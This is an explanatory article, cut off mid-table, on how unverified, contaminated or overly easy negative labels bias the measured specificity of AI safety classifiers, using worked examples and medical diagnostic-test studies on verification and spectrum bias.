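# Unverified Negative Labels and Inflated Specificity in Safety Classifier Evaluation

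## What specificity measures and where negative labels come from

A safety classifier is a program that sorts messages, answers, accounts or files into harmful and harmless ones. Developers call it a guard model when it screens the inputs or outputs of a language model. Like a medical test, a classifier can miss a harmful case or flag a harmless one. Specificity is the share of truly harmless cases that the classifier does not flag, and measuring it requires cases known to be harmless. Evaluators often have only cases that they assume to be harmless, so the specificity they report depends on that assumption. Medical researchers have studied the errors that such assumptions cause since the 1970s.

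Suppose a developer runs a new classifier on 10,000 ordinary chats and it flags 20. The developer counts all 20 as mistakes, divides the other 9,980 by 10,000 and reports a specificity of 99.8%. But nobody has read the chats. Some of the 20 may have been harmful and correctly flagged, and some of the 9,980 may have been harmful and missed. The 99.8% is therefore an apparent specificity, computed from the evaluation's labels whether or not they are correct. Each unread chat labeled harmless is an unverified negative. Depending on how evaluators obtained their negatives, such labels can push measured specificity up or down, or mainly inflate sensitivity.

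### The two-by-two table

A smaller example shows how the measures are related. Experts have read all 1,000 messages in a test set and found 50 harmful and 950 harmless. The classifier flags 40 of the harmful messages and 19 of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 (true positives) | 19 (false positives) | 59 |
| Not flagged | 10 (false negatives) | 931 (true negatives) | 941 |
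| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity, which machine-learning researchers usually call recall, is the share of harmful messages that the classifier flags, here 80% (40 of 50). Specificity is the share of harmless messages that it leaves unflagged, 98% (931 of 950). The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags, 2% (19 of 950), and equals one minus specificity. Precision, which doctors call the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged messages that are harmful, 68% (40 of 59). Prevalence is the share of all messages that are harmful, 5%. The flag rate, 59 of 1,000, is the only one of these quantities that can be calculated without knowing which messages are harmful, and the only one that the developer with the 10,000 unread chats has measured.

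In a two-by-two table whose columns are the true classes, sensitivity and specificity each use one column, while precision uses both. Precision therefore depends on how many cases the evaluator puts in each column. *Biostatistics*, an article on reading two-by-two tables, gives counts from Remein and Wilkerson's study of the Folin-Wu test, a chemical assay for blood glucose, in 70 diabetic patients and 510 "presumably healthy" people. The test was positive in 56 of the diabetics and negative in 461 of the others, for a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Its precision was 53% (56 of 105 positive results), but no clinic should expect that figure, because the researchers chose how many diabetics to test.

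*Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* describes sensitivity and specificity as generally stable for a given test, while predictive values change with prevalence. Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015), in *STARD 2015*, a reporting guideline for studies of diagnostic tests, consider it well established that neither measure is a fixed property of a test. The rates of false results vary with how patients present and which tests they have already had. The two views can be reconciled, because adding more harmless cases of the same kind doesn't change specificity, but adding harmless cases of a different kind may. A guard model could allow every question about cookery and still flag many questions from toxicology students, so a specificity figure always describes performance on a particular set of harmless cases.

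### What stands in for the truth

The table's columns require some way of telling harmful from harmless. In medicine this is the reference standard, which Bossuyt and colleagues define as the best available method for establishing whether a condition is present. They reserve "gold standard" for a method free of error. A reference standard may be a biopsy, an angiogram (an image of the blood vessels) or follow-up to see whether disease appears.

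Error-free reference standards are rare. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, point out that a tissue sample can miss the diseased spot, an inexperienced reader can misread a scan, and follow-up can stop too early. They cite a review of magnetic resonance imaging for early multiple sclerosis in which average follow-up ranged from 7 months to 14 years, and the studies with shorter follow-up tended to overestimate sensitivity and underestimate specificity. Presumably some patients with a suspicious scan developed the disease after the study had already counted them as healthy.

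Safety researchers use several reference standards in place of a biopsy. One is expert review. For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 model responses to serious mental health situations. Their agreement on whether a response was desirable ranged from 71% to 77%. A company's policy team can also set the standard. At Anthropic, designated members of the Trust & Safety team may read a consumer's conversation when they need to do so to enforce the company's Usage Policy.

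Panels of models are the cheapest option. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) merged samples from nine datasets into a benchmark of 32,460 conversations and had three models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, label every one. When all three agreed, their answer became the label, which settled 20,133 conversations. Human annotators decided the other 12,327. The models therefore disagreed on 38% of the conversations, but that includes disagreements about the category of harm as well as about whether there was any. The reference standard for the remaining 62% is the agreement of three models, although Mo and colleagues describe the benchmark as human-annotated.

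Unlike the presence of a tumour, the harmfulness of a message depends partly on the policy the reader applies, so two careful readers can disagree without either making a mistake. In *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict misconduct by language models, human annotators using a scale from 0 to 5 reached an average agreement coefficient of only 0.469, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When a classifier disagrees with such a label, it is not obvious that the label is the one to trust.

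### Four ways to become a negative

A case can be labeled harmless because somebody checked it, because it comes from a source that evaluators presume harmless, because a model gave it a low score, or because nobody reported or removed it, and the label looks the same whatever the reason.

*Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) uses verified negative labels to test whether guard models allow permitted actions. Three annotators with experience in security and access control sorted 200 cases into lawful and forbidden. Each worked alone from a shared guideline, with the same information as the models but not their predictions. They agreed unanimously on 186 cases, and their agreement coefficient was 0.91. Discussion of the other 14 cases changed three majority labels. These labels are about as reliable as any in safety work, but there are few of them. With at most 200 lawful cases, each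 false alarm lowers measured specificity by at least half a percentage point.

Evaluators who need thousands of negatives usually take them from existing datasets. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) measured its detector's specificity on seven such datasets, including school mathematics problems (GSM8k), exam questions (MMLU) and general instructions (Alpaca), and treated every flag as a false positive. That assumption is safe for arithmetic but less obviously so for open-ended instructions, of which the detector flagged roughly 3% to 6%, depending on the underlying model. The 510 "presumably healthy" people in the blood glucose study were likewise assumed to be negative. Pavlou and colleagues warn that separately recruited controls tend to be the "healthiest of the healthy", which leads to overestimates of specificity.

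Negative labels can also come from presuming that ordinary users' conversations are harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) measured over-refusal on 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai. Most such conversations are surely harmless, but not all. In *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of public chatbot conversations, automatic classifiers flagged 2.9% of user messages as toxic, compared with 3.08% and 6.05% in two older collections. Some of these flags are false positives, so the rates give only a rough idea of what real traffic contains.

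*When Benign Is Unverified* (2026), a malware forensics paper, uses snapshots of computer memory, some with malware and some supposedly without. In two versions of the dataset, none of the supposedly clean snapshots could serve as a verified baseline, because all 15 in one version and all 18 in the other showed at least one warning sign, such as injected code or connections resembling those that malware makes to its operators. These signs don't prove infection, and they are poor evidence of it, since the supposedly clean group in the 15-snapshot version averaged more injections than the infected group (11.73 against 10.93). Whether the controls were clean therefore cannot be determined from these data.

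The third source of negative labels is a low score from an existing model. For *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected 7,599 user messages from a public chatbot demo and ran them through Perspective API, a toxicity-scoring service. They labelled the 4,668 lowest-scoring messages non-toxic without reading them and read the other 2,931, which saved about 60% of the labour. In an earlier trial on messages that people had read in full, the cut-off missed an estimated 1 of 48 toxic messages. Their published test results use only human-labelled messages, but anyone who takes negatives from the full dataset will also include the unread ones.

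The remaining cases count as harmless only because no one acted on them. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023), which describes a chatbot training dataset built by volunteers who moderated one another's contributions, compares deleted messages with retained ones. Detoxify, an automatic toxicity classifier, rated the deleted messages as more toxic on average, but the averages were small in both groups, and moderators had also deleted messages for bad grammar or factual errors. Retention is therefore an imperfect sign that a message is harmless even where people were checking, and a weaker one on platforms where moderators check only after a complaint.

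*Verification bias*, from Catalog of Bias, gives a close medical counterpart in which researchers evaluated a blood test for pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung. Patients who tested positive had a lung scan, while those who tested negative had only routine follow-up. A patient who tested negative would be recorded as healthy if their clot caused no symptoms or the symptoms passed in the meantime.

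### Why negatives go unchecked

When negative results go unverified in medicine, it is usually because the reference standard, such as angiography, biopsy or surgery, is invasive, expensive or risky. Catalog of Bias notes that patients and clinicians are less likely to proceed to these procedures after a negative first test. Studies of the faecal occult blood test, which screens for bowel cancer, often give a colonoscopy only to people who test positive. It would be hard to justify giving colonoscopies to a large number of apparently healthy people just to estimate specificity more accurately.

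Reading messages poses no physical risk, but it can expose personal information. Lin and colleagues therefore labeled the messages themselves instead of hiring crowd workers, and they describe the process as highly costly. Privacy restricts review more at companies with far more data. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, which applies to its most capable models, staff cannot read retained conversations by default. They can review them through a controlled path, for example when an automated system has flagged the content. This protects users, but it also means that the classifier's own output helps determine which conversations a person reads, just as test results helped determine who was examined in the colonoscopy studies.

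Checking negative labels also looks pointless because positives are so rare. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contained indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent and that 0.01% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At those rates, someone reading random messages would need to read about 2,000 to find one of the first kind and about 10,000 to find one of the second. Few teams will do that when they can assume every message is negative and be right almost every time.

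### Precision when harm is rare

Because harmful interactions are rare, a deployed classifier's usefulness depends most heavily on its specificity. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) contrasts hundreds of millions of safe interactions a day with the much rarer cases that call for caution. For every 100 million harmless interactions, a classifier with a false positive rate of 1% wrongly flags a million, and one with a rate of 0.1% wrongly flags 100,000.

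Precision at a given prevalence follows directly from the two-by-two table. In the form used in *PreAct-Bench*:

precision = (prevalence × sensitivity) ÷ [prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)]

The first term counts the harmful cases that the classifier catches, and the second counts the harmless ones that it flags by mistake. A mediocre test can have a high positive predictive value when the condition is common. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care* gives the example of a medical test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Its positive predictive value is 82% when half the patients are ill and 19% when one in twenty is.

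Safety classifiers work at much lower prevalence. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, calculate what would happen to 100,000 interactions under a hypothetical defence against impersonation fraud that stops 90% of attacks:

| Prevalence of attacks | False positive rate | Attacks stopped | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 900 | 990 | 47.6% |
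| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 47.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, a classifier with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate raises about eleven false alarms for every attack it catches. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% reduces that to about one. Raising sensitivity to 100% would catch only one more attack in every ten, and at the 1% false positive rate precision would still be about 9%. Ho and colleagues recommend reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates, since these are rarely known precisely. They also note that low precision can be tolerable when an intervention takes little effort and the harm is large, as with a callback before a big money transfer.

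A classifier with a 1% false positive rate is thus a nuisance and one with a 0.1% rate is a usable tool, a difference of nine false positives per thousand negatives. Mislabelled negatives can be nearly as numerous as the true false positives. If 1 in 1,000 of the developer's 10,000 chats is harmful, the set contains ten harmful chats. A classifier that caught nine of them and wrongly flagged 11 harmless chats would produce 20 flags. A classifier that missed all ten and wrongly flagged 20 harmless chats would also produce 20 flags. The developer would report 99.8% specificity for both, although precision is 45% for the first and zero for the second.

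## How unverified negatives change measured specificity

An evaluator who has not checked every case may drop the unchecked ones, count them as harmless, or take all the harmless cases from a source that contains some harmful cases or lacks difficult harmless ones. In each situation, simple arithmetic gives the direction of the error in measured specificity and often its size.

### Dropping the cases nobody checked

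Alonzo (2014), in *Verification Bias—Impact and Methods for Correction When Assessing Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests*, imagines 1,000 people taking a screening test for a disease that 100 of them have. The test has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, so it flags 80 of the 100 sick people and 90 of the 900 healthy ones. Doctors then apply the reference standard to all 170 people who tested positive but to only a tenth of the 830 who tested negative, a practice medical researchers call partial verification.

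| | Found diseased | Found healthy | Not checked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 80 | 90 | 0 | 170 |
| Test negative | 2 | 81 | 747 | 830 |

An analyst who drops the 747 unchecked people computes a sensitivity of 98% (80 of 82) and a specificity of 47% (81 of 171). The test is actually better at clearing healthy people than at finding disease, but these figures make it look the other way around. Specificity comes out too low because the calculation keeps all 90 false positives but drops nine-tenths of the true negatives.

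Precision is 47% (80 of 170) with or without the unchecked people, because it uses only those who tested positive, and the doctors checked all of them. Leaving out the unchecked people doesn't bias the share of negative results that are correct either, because the 83 people the doctors checked are a fair sample of the 830 who tested negative. Partial verification distorts only the measures that combine people from both rows of the table, such as specificity.

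If reviewers check every flagged case and a share *v* of the unflagged ones, and the analyst drops the rest, then

apparent specificity = (*v* × specificity) ÷ (*v* × specificity + 1 − specificity)

With *v* at 10% and a true specificity of 90%, this gives Alonzo's 47%. The distortion can also be large for a very good classifier. Suppose a safety team reads every flagged chat and one in a hundred of the others. Among 100,000 harmless chats, a classifier with a specificity of 99.9% wrongly flags 100, and the team reads all of them. It reads only 999 of the other 99,900. The team would compute a specificity of 90.9% from the chats it has read.

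A team that knows its own sampling rates can undo the error by scaling the checked negatives back up to their full number, as the Begg–Greenes correction does in medicine. Cronin and Vickers (2008) show in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* why this correction is less dependable for sensitivity. In their hypothetical study, 500 patients have a scan. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and five of those have cancer. Correction lowers sensitivity from 91% to 57% and raises specificity from 58% to 91%. If only one of the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found cancer, the corrected sensitivity would have been 87%, and if none had, it would have been 100%. The corrected specificity would have been 92% in both cases. In this example, 40 checked negatives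 are enough to estimate specificity but far too few to estimate sensitivity.

### Counting the unchecked cases as harmless

Suppose the analyst keeps all 1,000 of Alonzo's people and records the 747 unchecked ones as healthy. Of the 918 people then counted as healthy, 828 tested negative, so the apparent specificity is 90.2%. This is almost exactly right, even though 18 of the 918 are sick. The apparent sensitivity is still 98%, because those 18 people are missing from the diseased group, where they would have made up nearly a fifth of the total.

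The 18 missed messages barely change measured specificity because they make up only 2% of the messages presumed harmless. They lower the measured false positive rate by the same proportion, so a true rate of 10% is measured as 9.8%. Harmful messages are usually much rarer than this in the traffic that safety classifiers screen. If one message in 1,000 is harmful and the classifier misses half of those, the missed messages make up 0.05% of the presumed harmless ones, and a false positive rate of 0.1% is still measured as 0.100%.

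Ringham, Alonzo and colleagues (2010), in *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased*, worked out the same effect for breast cancer screening, where women have a biopsy only after a suspicious result. Their model assumes that 1% of the women have cancer, that the test has a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 76%, and that one woman in ten has some other procedure, such as a preventive mastectomy, that reveals her true condition. Observed sensitivity rises to about 98%, a relative increase of 14%, while observed specificity rises only to 76.03%. The bias in sensitivity doesn't depend on prevalence, but the bias in specificity grows as cancer becomes more common. Their formulas give an observed specificity of 76.3% when one woman in ten has cancer and 78.7% when half do.

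Real screening trials can miss many cases this way. Ringham and colleagues cite a mammography trial in which both screening tests and the usual year of follow-up missed 81 of 335 cancers. The investigators found those 81 only because they had planned a longer follow-up.

Researchers usually give the negatives a weaker check, such as a year of follow-up instead of a biopsy, rather than leave them unchecked. This is called differential verification. Pavlou and colleagues expect it to inflate both sensitivity and specificity when people who tested positive get the better reference standard. Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023), who reviewed 110 methodological articles in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, say that the direction can vary. Both can be right, because follow-up that only misses disease has the same effect as counting unchecked people as healthy, but a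 weaker standard may also label healthy people as sick. Each such error turns a true negative into a false negative, which lowers both measures.

Dropping the 747 people and counting them as healthy give opposite extremes of specificity. Alonzo describes Kosinski and Barnhart's method for listing every pair of sensitivity and specificity values consistent with the observed data, which supposes in turn that none, one, two and so on up to all of the unchecked people are sick. If none of the 747 is sick, specificity is 90.2% and sensitivity is 98%. If all of them are, specificity is 47% and sensitivity is about 10%. Dropping the unchecked people therefore gives the 98% sensitivity of the first case and the 47% specificity of the second, a combination that no assumption about the 747 could produce.

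A safety team does the equivalent of counting unchecked people as healthy when it reads every flagged chat and presumes the rest are harmless. The specificity it computes will be about right, but the sensitivity will be 100% no matter how many harmful chats the classifier missed.

### Harmful cases in the harmless pool

The developer with 10,000 unread chats counts every flag as a false alarm. Let *c* be the contamination, the share of the supposedly harmless pool that is in fact harmful. The classifier flags harmful chats at a rate equal to its sensitivity and harmless ones at its false positive rate, so

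flag rate = *c* × sensitivity + (1 − *c*) × false positive rate

Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, derive this relation for any pool that mixes positive and negative cases. If 100 of 100,000 chats are harmful (0.1% contamination), a classifier with 90% sensitivity and a 0.1% false positive rate flags 90 of them and about 100 of the 99,900 harmless chats. The flag rate is 0.19%, so counting every chat as harmless gives an apparent specificity of 99.81%, when the true one is 99.9%. Contamination of this kind makes specificity look worse, whereas the 18 missed patients in Alonzo's table made it look slightly better.

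How much worse depends on how good the classifier is. The table keeps the contamination at 0.1% and the sensitivity at 90%.

| True false positive rate | Flag rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10.08% |
| 1% | 1.09% |
| 0.1% | 0.19% |
| 0.01% | 0.10% |

If one in a thousand chats in an unread negative pool is harmful, a crude classifier's measured false alarm rate barely changes, but the best classifier in the table appears to have ten times its true rate. An unread pool therefore measures false alarms less accurately as developers reduce them.

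Rearranging the formula shows that the flag rate exceeds the false positive rate by *c* × (sensitivity − false positive rate). This difference is positive when the classifier flags harmful cases more often than harmless ones, as any useful classifier does. The flag rate is therefore an upper bound on the false positive rate, so an evaluator can report one minus the flag rate as a minimum specificity without reading any of the cases.

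The bound depends on the classifier's sensitivity to the harmful cases actually in the pool, which may be harder to catch than those in a benchmark. If somebody has already used the classifier to clean the pool, the remaining harmful cases are the ones it misses. The formula then reduces to (1 − *c*) × false positive rate, and the flag rate falls slightly below the true rate, as it did with Alonzo's 18 patients. For the bound to hold, the harmless part of the pool must also resemble the traffic the classifier will be used on. The measured flag rate is also subject to chance, and 20 flags in 10,000 chats are compatible with a long-run rate anywhere between about 0.12% and 0.31%.

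Contamination can also rank two classifiers in the wrong order. A classifier with 40% sensitivity and a 0.12% false positive rate is worse than the one above on both measures. On the contaminated pool, however, it flags 0.16% of chats and the better classifier flags 0.19%, so the weaker one appears to have higher specificity. This happens because the evaluator counts each harmful chat a classifier catches as a false positive, and the better classifier catches more of them.

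This happens in medical testing when the reference standard misses disease. *Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy* (2018) examined five tests for campylobacter, a gut infection, on 623 patient samples. The usual reference standard, bacterial culture, almost never gives a false positive but misses some infections. When a new test detects one of those missed infections, the result counts as a false positive, so scoring the new tests against culture understated their specificity.

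*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (2015) illustrates the same mechanism with a constructed example. One person in five is sick, and the reference test detects half of the sick and never misclassifies a healthy person. A tenth of the population is therefore sick but recorded as healthy, which is 11% of everyone recorded as healthy. With this contamination, the formula gives a flag rate of 17.8% for a new test with a sensitivity of 80% and a true specificity of 90%, and the paper reports the corresponding apparent specificity of 82.2%.

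Contamination depends on how common harm is, so apparent specificity does too. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, uses simulations to show that specificity, which in theory does not depend on prevalence, varies with it when the reference standard is imperfect. Contamination is not the same as prevalence, however. If users report half of all harmful messages and the developer removes those before labeling the rest harmless, a prevalence of 0.1% results in contamination of 0.05%.

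### Harmless cases that are too easy

An evaluator worried about contamination may use only obviously harmless cases. This removes the harmful cases, but also the harmless ones that a classifier is most likely to get wrong.

Suppose 5% of the harmless messages in real traffic are hard negatives, such as questions from toxicology students, and the classifier flags 20% of these and 0.1% of the rest. Of 100,000 harmless messages, it flags 1,000 of the 5,000 hard ones and 95 of the 95,000 easy ones, so its true false positive rate is 1.1%. An evaluation on only the easy messages would measure a false positive rate of 0.1%, and specificity would appear to be 99.9% instead of 98.9%. That figure would be wrong for real traffic even if the evaluator had verified every label in the test set.

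An evaluator can also underestimate specificity by filling the test set with difficult cases. If half of the negatives in the test set are hard, the same classifier flags 10% of all the negatives, and its specificity seems to be about 90%. Hard negatives are useful for finding weaknesses, but the evaluator can estimate specificity in use only after weighting the hard and easy cases by their shares of real traffic.

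Biologists face a choice between contaminated and easy negatives when they predict which proteins of a virus or bacterium bind to which human proteins. Laboratories record the pairs that bind but rarely the pairs that do not, so researchers must construct negatives. Random pairs will include a few that do bind, so some researchers accept a pair as negative only if its human protein is sufficiently unlike the ones known to bind the same target. In *On the choice of negative examples for prediction of host-pathogen protein interactions*, Neumann, Roy and colleagues (2022) varied the permitted similarity from 10% to 100% and tested four prediction models on each version of the data. At the strictest settings, all four were close to perfect, including a simple one that only counts short fragments of the protein sequence. With no restriction, that simple model was little better than random guessing.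 They write that selecting negatives in this way makes the test set "easy by construction".

They judge the remedy to be more harmful than the contamination it addresses, which is small because few random pairs bind. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines precision and sensitivity, so the experiment shows inflated overall performance but does not isolate specificity. The mechanism still acts through the negatives, as in the toxicology example. Whether to use such a remedy is a closer call for safety classifiers, because even slight contamination matters at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

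Dropping doubtful cases has a similar effect. Stahlmann and colleagues note that studies that exclude patients with indeterminate results may overstate accuracy, because they keep only patients who are clearly sick or clearly healthy. A benchmark that discards every message its annotators disagreed on will probably also lose a large part of its hard negatives.

### Negatives chosen by a tool with the same blind spots

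Evaluators often use an existing model to select the harmless cases, as Lin and colleagues did when they labelled the lowest-scoring messages non-toxic without reading them. Suppose that a new classifier wrongly flags 100 of 10,000 harmless messages, a false positive rate of 1%. The evaluator first runs an older filter and keeps only the messages it does not flag. If the filter was trained on similar data, it will wrongly flag many of the same messages. If it removes 80 of those 100 and no others, the new classifier flags 20 of the remaining 9,920, and its false positive rate appears to be 0.2%.

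Measured specificity is inflated because the filter and the new classifier tend to wrongly flag the same harmless messages. If the filter removed 2% of all harmless messages without regard to the new classifier's mistakes, it would leave 98 false alarms among 9,800 messages, and the false alarm rate would still be 1%.

Shared mistakes can also hide the effect of contamination. In the typhoid example, when the new test and the reference test tend to miss the same patients, with a correlation of 0.4, the apparent specificity rises from 82.2% to 84.0%. The new test catches fewer of the sick people the reference labeled healthy, so fewer of its correct positives are counted as false alarms. The paper also includes a reference test that makes mistakes on healthy people as well as sick ones. Against this reference, a new test with a true specificity of 90% has an apparent specificity of 87.0% if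 the two tests' mistakes are independent, 93.5% if they have a correlation of 0.4, and 98.3% if the correlation is 0.7. The same imperfect reference can therefore make specificity look lower or higher than it is, depending on how much its mistakes overlap with the new test's.

An accurate reference standard may still lack independence. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (2026), a review of software that looks for infection at the roots of teeth, treats the two properties separately. A dentist's label is not an independent reference if it is based on the same X-ray that the software reads. According to the review, that is acceptable if the software is claimed only to find what is visible on the X-ray, but a problem if it is claimed to detect the disease. Similarly, a person's label for a chat is not independent if it is based on the same text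 that the classifier reads. The label is adequate for judging whether the text breaks a policy, but it is weak evidence of what the user meant to do.

### Estimating accuracy from positive and unlabelled data

Machine-learning researchers have tried to measure accuracy without any verified negatives. In positive-unlabelled learning, they have some cases known to be positive and a larger pool of unknown ones. *Assessing Binary Classifiers Using Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Claesen, De Smet and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of health insurance records that identify some people as diabetic, while the rest include many undiagnosed diabetics.

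Sensitivity is the easy part, because the evaluator can run the classifier on the known positives and count the flags. The false positive rate then follows from solving the flag-rate formula the other way round:

false positive rate = (flag rate − *c* × sensitivity) ÷ (1 − *c*)

The correction depends on knowing *c*. In the example with a flag rate of 0.19% and a sensitivity of 90%, a contamination of 0.1% gives the correct false positive rate of 0.1%. If the evaluator guesses 0.05%, the result is 0.145%, and a guess of 0.2% gives 0.01%. Guesses above about 0.21% can be ruled out because they give a negative rate. Without further information, any false positive rate from zero to 0.19% fits the data.

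Jain and colleagues tested the correction on 12 public datasets whose true labels they knew. Their main measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Treating the unlabelled pool as negative consistently understated AUC. The correction worked well with the true contamination and, on average, about as well with contamination estimated from the data, but some corrections that used estimates failed. In a dataset about bank customers, the true AUC was 0.884 and the uncorrected figure was 0.042 too low. Correcting with the true contamination reduced the error to 0.007, but correcting with an estimate increased it to between 0.088 and 0.115, which made the result less accurate than the uncorrected figure.

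Contamination is hard to estimate because a pool in which 1% of cases look exactly like known positives may contain 1% positives, or it may contain none and a few negatives that look the same. Estimation algorithms resolve this ambiguity by assuming that no part of the negative class is indistinguishable from the positive class. When that assumption fails, they give only an upper limit on the contamination. It clearly fails for safety classifiers, since a poisoner and a toxicology student can type the same question. An evaluator who treats the upper limit as the true value will subtract too much from the flag rate and overstate specificity.

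The correction also requires the known positives to be a fair sample of all positives, which Saunders and Freitas (2022), in *Evaluating the Predictive Performance of Positive-Unlabelled Classifiers*, call the "selected completely at random" assumption. Claesen and colleagues warn that their upper and lower bounds on the false positive rate fail if the choice of cases to label was biased. Known harmful messages tend to come from user reports, earlier flags or testers writing blunt requests, none of which is a random sample. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of the testers' prompts but only half of the harmful messages in real traffic. If contamination and the true false positive rate are both 0.1%, the flag rate is 0.15%, and a correction that assumes the 95% catch rate gives a false positive rate of 0.055%. The correction therefore overstates specificity, which the raw flag rate understated.

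An evaluation can sometimes rank classifiers correctly even when it cannot measure their performance accurately. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, prove that the classifier with the higher expected AUC against an unlabelled pool also has the higher true AUC, whatever the contamination. Claesen and colleagues, however, give an example in which two models swap AUC ranks when the assumed contamination rises from zero to 10%. Jain and colleagues' conversion formula is consistent with the proof, since it rescales every classifier's AUC in the same way. The guarantee does not extend to specificity at a fixed threshold, as the example of the weaker classifier with fewer flags showed. To rank classifiers by overall accuracy, Wang and colleagues still need to know or estimate the share of positives.

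Researchers in this field do not fully trust such estimates. Of the 51 papers that Saunders and Freitas reviewed, 42 tested their methods on data with known labels, hiding some labels for training and keeping a fully labelled test set. Five others reported an accuracy score on real unlabelled data without saying that it depended on the random-selection assumption. Wang and colleagues found that many methods implicitly rely on verified negatives to choose their settings, although the methods are meant to work without them.

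### What the evaluator still has to check

Saunders and Freitas recommend finding out the true labels of at least some unlabelled cases, such as those the classifier scores as most likely to be positive. This is an efficient way to estimate specificity. An evaluator who read the 190 flagged chats in the pool of 100,000 would find 90 harmful chats and 100 false alarms, giving a false positive rate of 0.1%. The ten harmful chats that the classifier missed would remain in the denominator, but they are too few to make a visible difference. Sensitivity calculated from the same labels would be too high because it would leave out those ten. To estimate sensitivity in the pool, the evaluator would also have to read a random sample of unflagged chats, of which only about one in 10,000 is harmful.

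Random choice matters because reviewers who pick cases for other reasons can create patterns that do not exist elsewhere. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three models to predict from an electrocardiogram which emergency patients had a blocked artery needing treatment. Only patients whom doctors had sent for cardiac catheterisation, an invasive examination, had labels. The models reached an AUC of 0.740 to 0.770 among these patients, but only 0.381 to 0.478 among patients who had no such testing, worse than guessing.

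Doctors send patients with a normal recording for catheterisation mainly when something else, such as symptoms or a blood test, is alarming. Among the examined patients, a normal-looking recording can therefore go along with disease, and a model can learn that misleading link. The comparison is not exact, because Schubert and colleagues had no diagnosis for the untested patients and used heart attacks, deaths and similar events within 30 days instead. The drop is in overall ranking, so it cannot be divided between sensitivity and specificity. A safety team selects cases in much the same way when it opens conversations because of an account's history, which the classifier does not see.

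Reading the cases in a pool cannot correct for the hard negatives it lacks, so the evaluator needs harmless cases drawn from the traffic itself. The table gives the worked examples. In its last four rows, sensitivity is measured on known harmful cases.

| What the evaluator does | True specificity | Apparent specificity | Error in specificity | Error in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops the unchecked cases after checking mostly positives | 90% | 47% | Understated | Overstated (80% reads as 98%) |
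| Counts unchecked test-negatives as harmless | 90% | 90.2% | Slightly overstated | Overstated (80% reads as 98%) |
| Treats a contaminated pool as harmless | 99.9% | 99.81% | Understated | None |
| Tests only on easy harmless cases | 98.9% | 99.9% | Overstated | None |
| Makes half of the harmless cases hard ones | 98.9% | About 90% | Understated | None |
| Selects negatives with a tool that makes the same mistakes | 99% | 99.8% | Overstated | None |

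## Studies of single medical tests

Arithmetic gives the direction of each error but not its size in practice. Medical researchers estimated the size for individual tests by trying a test on new kinds of patients or by recalculating its accuracy to allow for patients whose diagnosis nobody had checked. Such a study can show how much one way of choosing or checking patients changed one test's specificity. Comparisons across many tests are needed to show how often that happens and how large the effect usually is.

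### Healthy controls and sick ones

Spectrum bias is the error caused by evaluating a test on cases that are easier or harder than those seen in use. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, trace the idea to a 1978 article by David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein. Ransohoff and Feinstein observed that a test's sensitivity and specificity could differ between groups of patients, for example by severity of disease. Two of their examples were blood tests, one for bowel cancer and one for bacterial infection, that had looked excellent at first but later proved disappointing.

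The cancer test measures carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA), a protein that bowel tumours release into the blood. Thomson, Krupey and colleagues (1969), in *The Radioimmunoassay of Circulating Carcinoembryonic Antigen of the Human Digestive System*, described the test as simple and highly specific. *Evaluation of a radioimmunoassay for carcinoembryonic antigen of the human digestive system* (LeBel, Deodhar and Brown, 1972) recounts the first results. The antigen appeared in 35 of 36 patients with cancer of the colon or rectum, but not in healthy people or in patients with diseases of other organ systems. These figures give a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 100%.

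The Cleveland doctors then tried the test themselves, with materials supplied by Phil Gold, one of its inventors. In their first series it detected only 65% of colorectal cancers. It was positive in one of 43 healthy people, but in 70% of patients with deep inflammation of the bowel wall. They improved the assay and ran it double-blind on 154 more cases.

| Patients | Tested | Positive | Share with the correct result |
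|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal cancer | 56 | 46 | 82% |
| Healthy people | 14 | 2 | 86% |
| Deep inflammation of the bowel wall | 18 | 14 | 22% |
| Chronic inflammation of the bowel lining | 8 | 6 | 25% |
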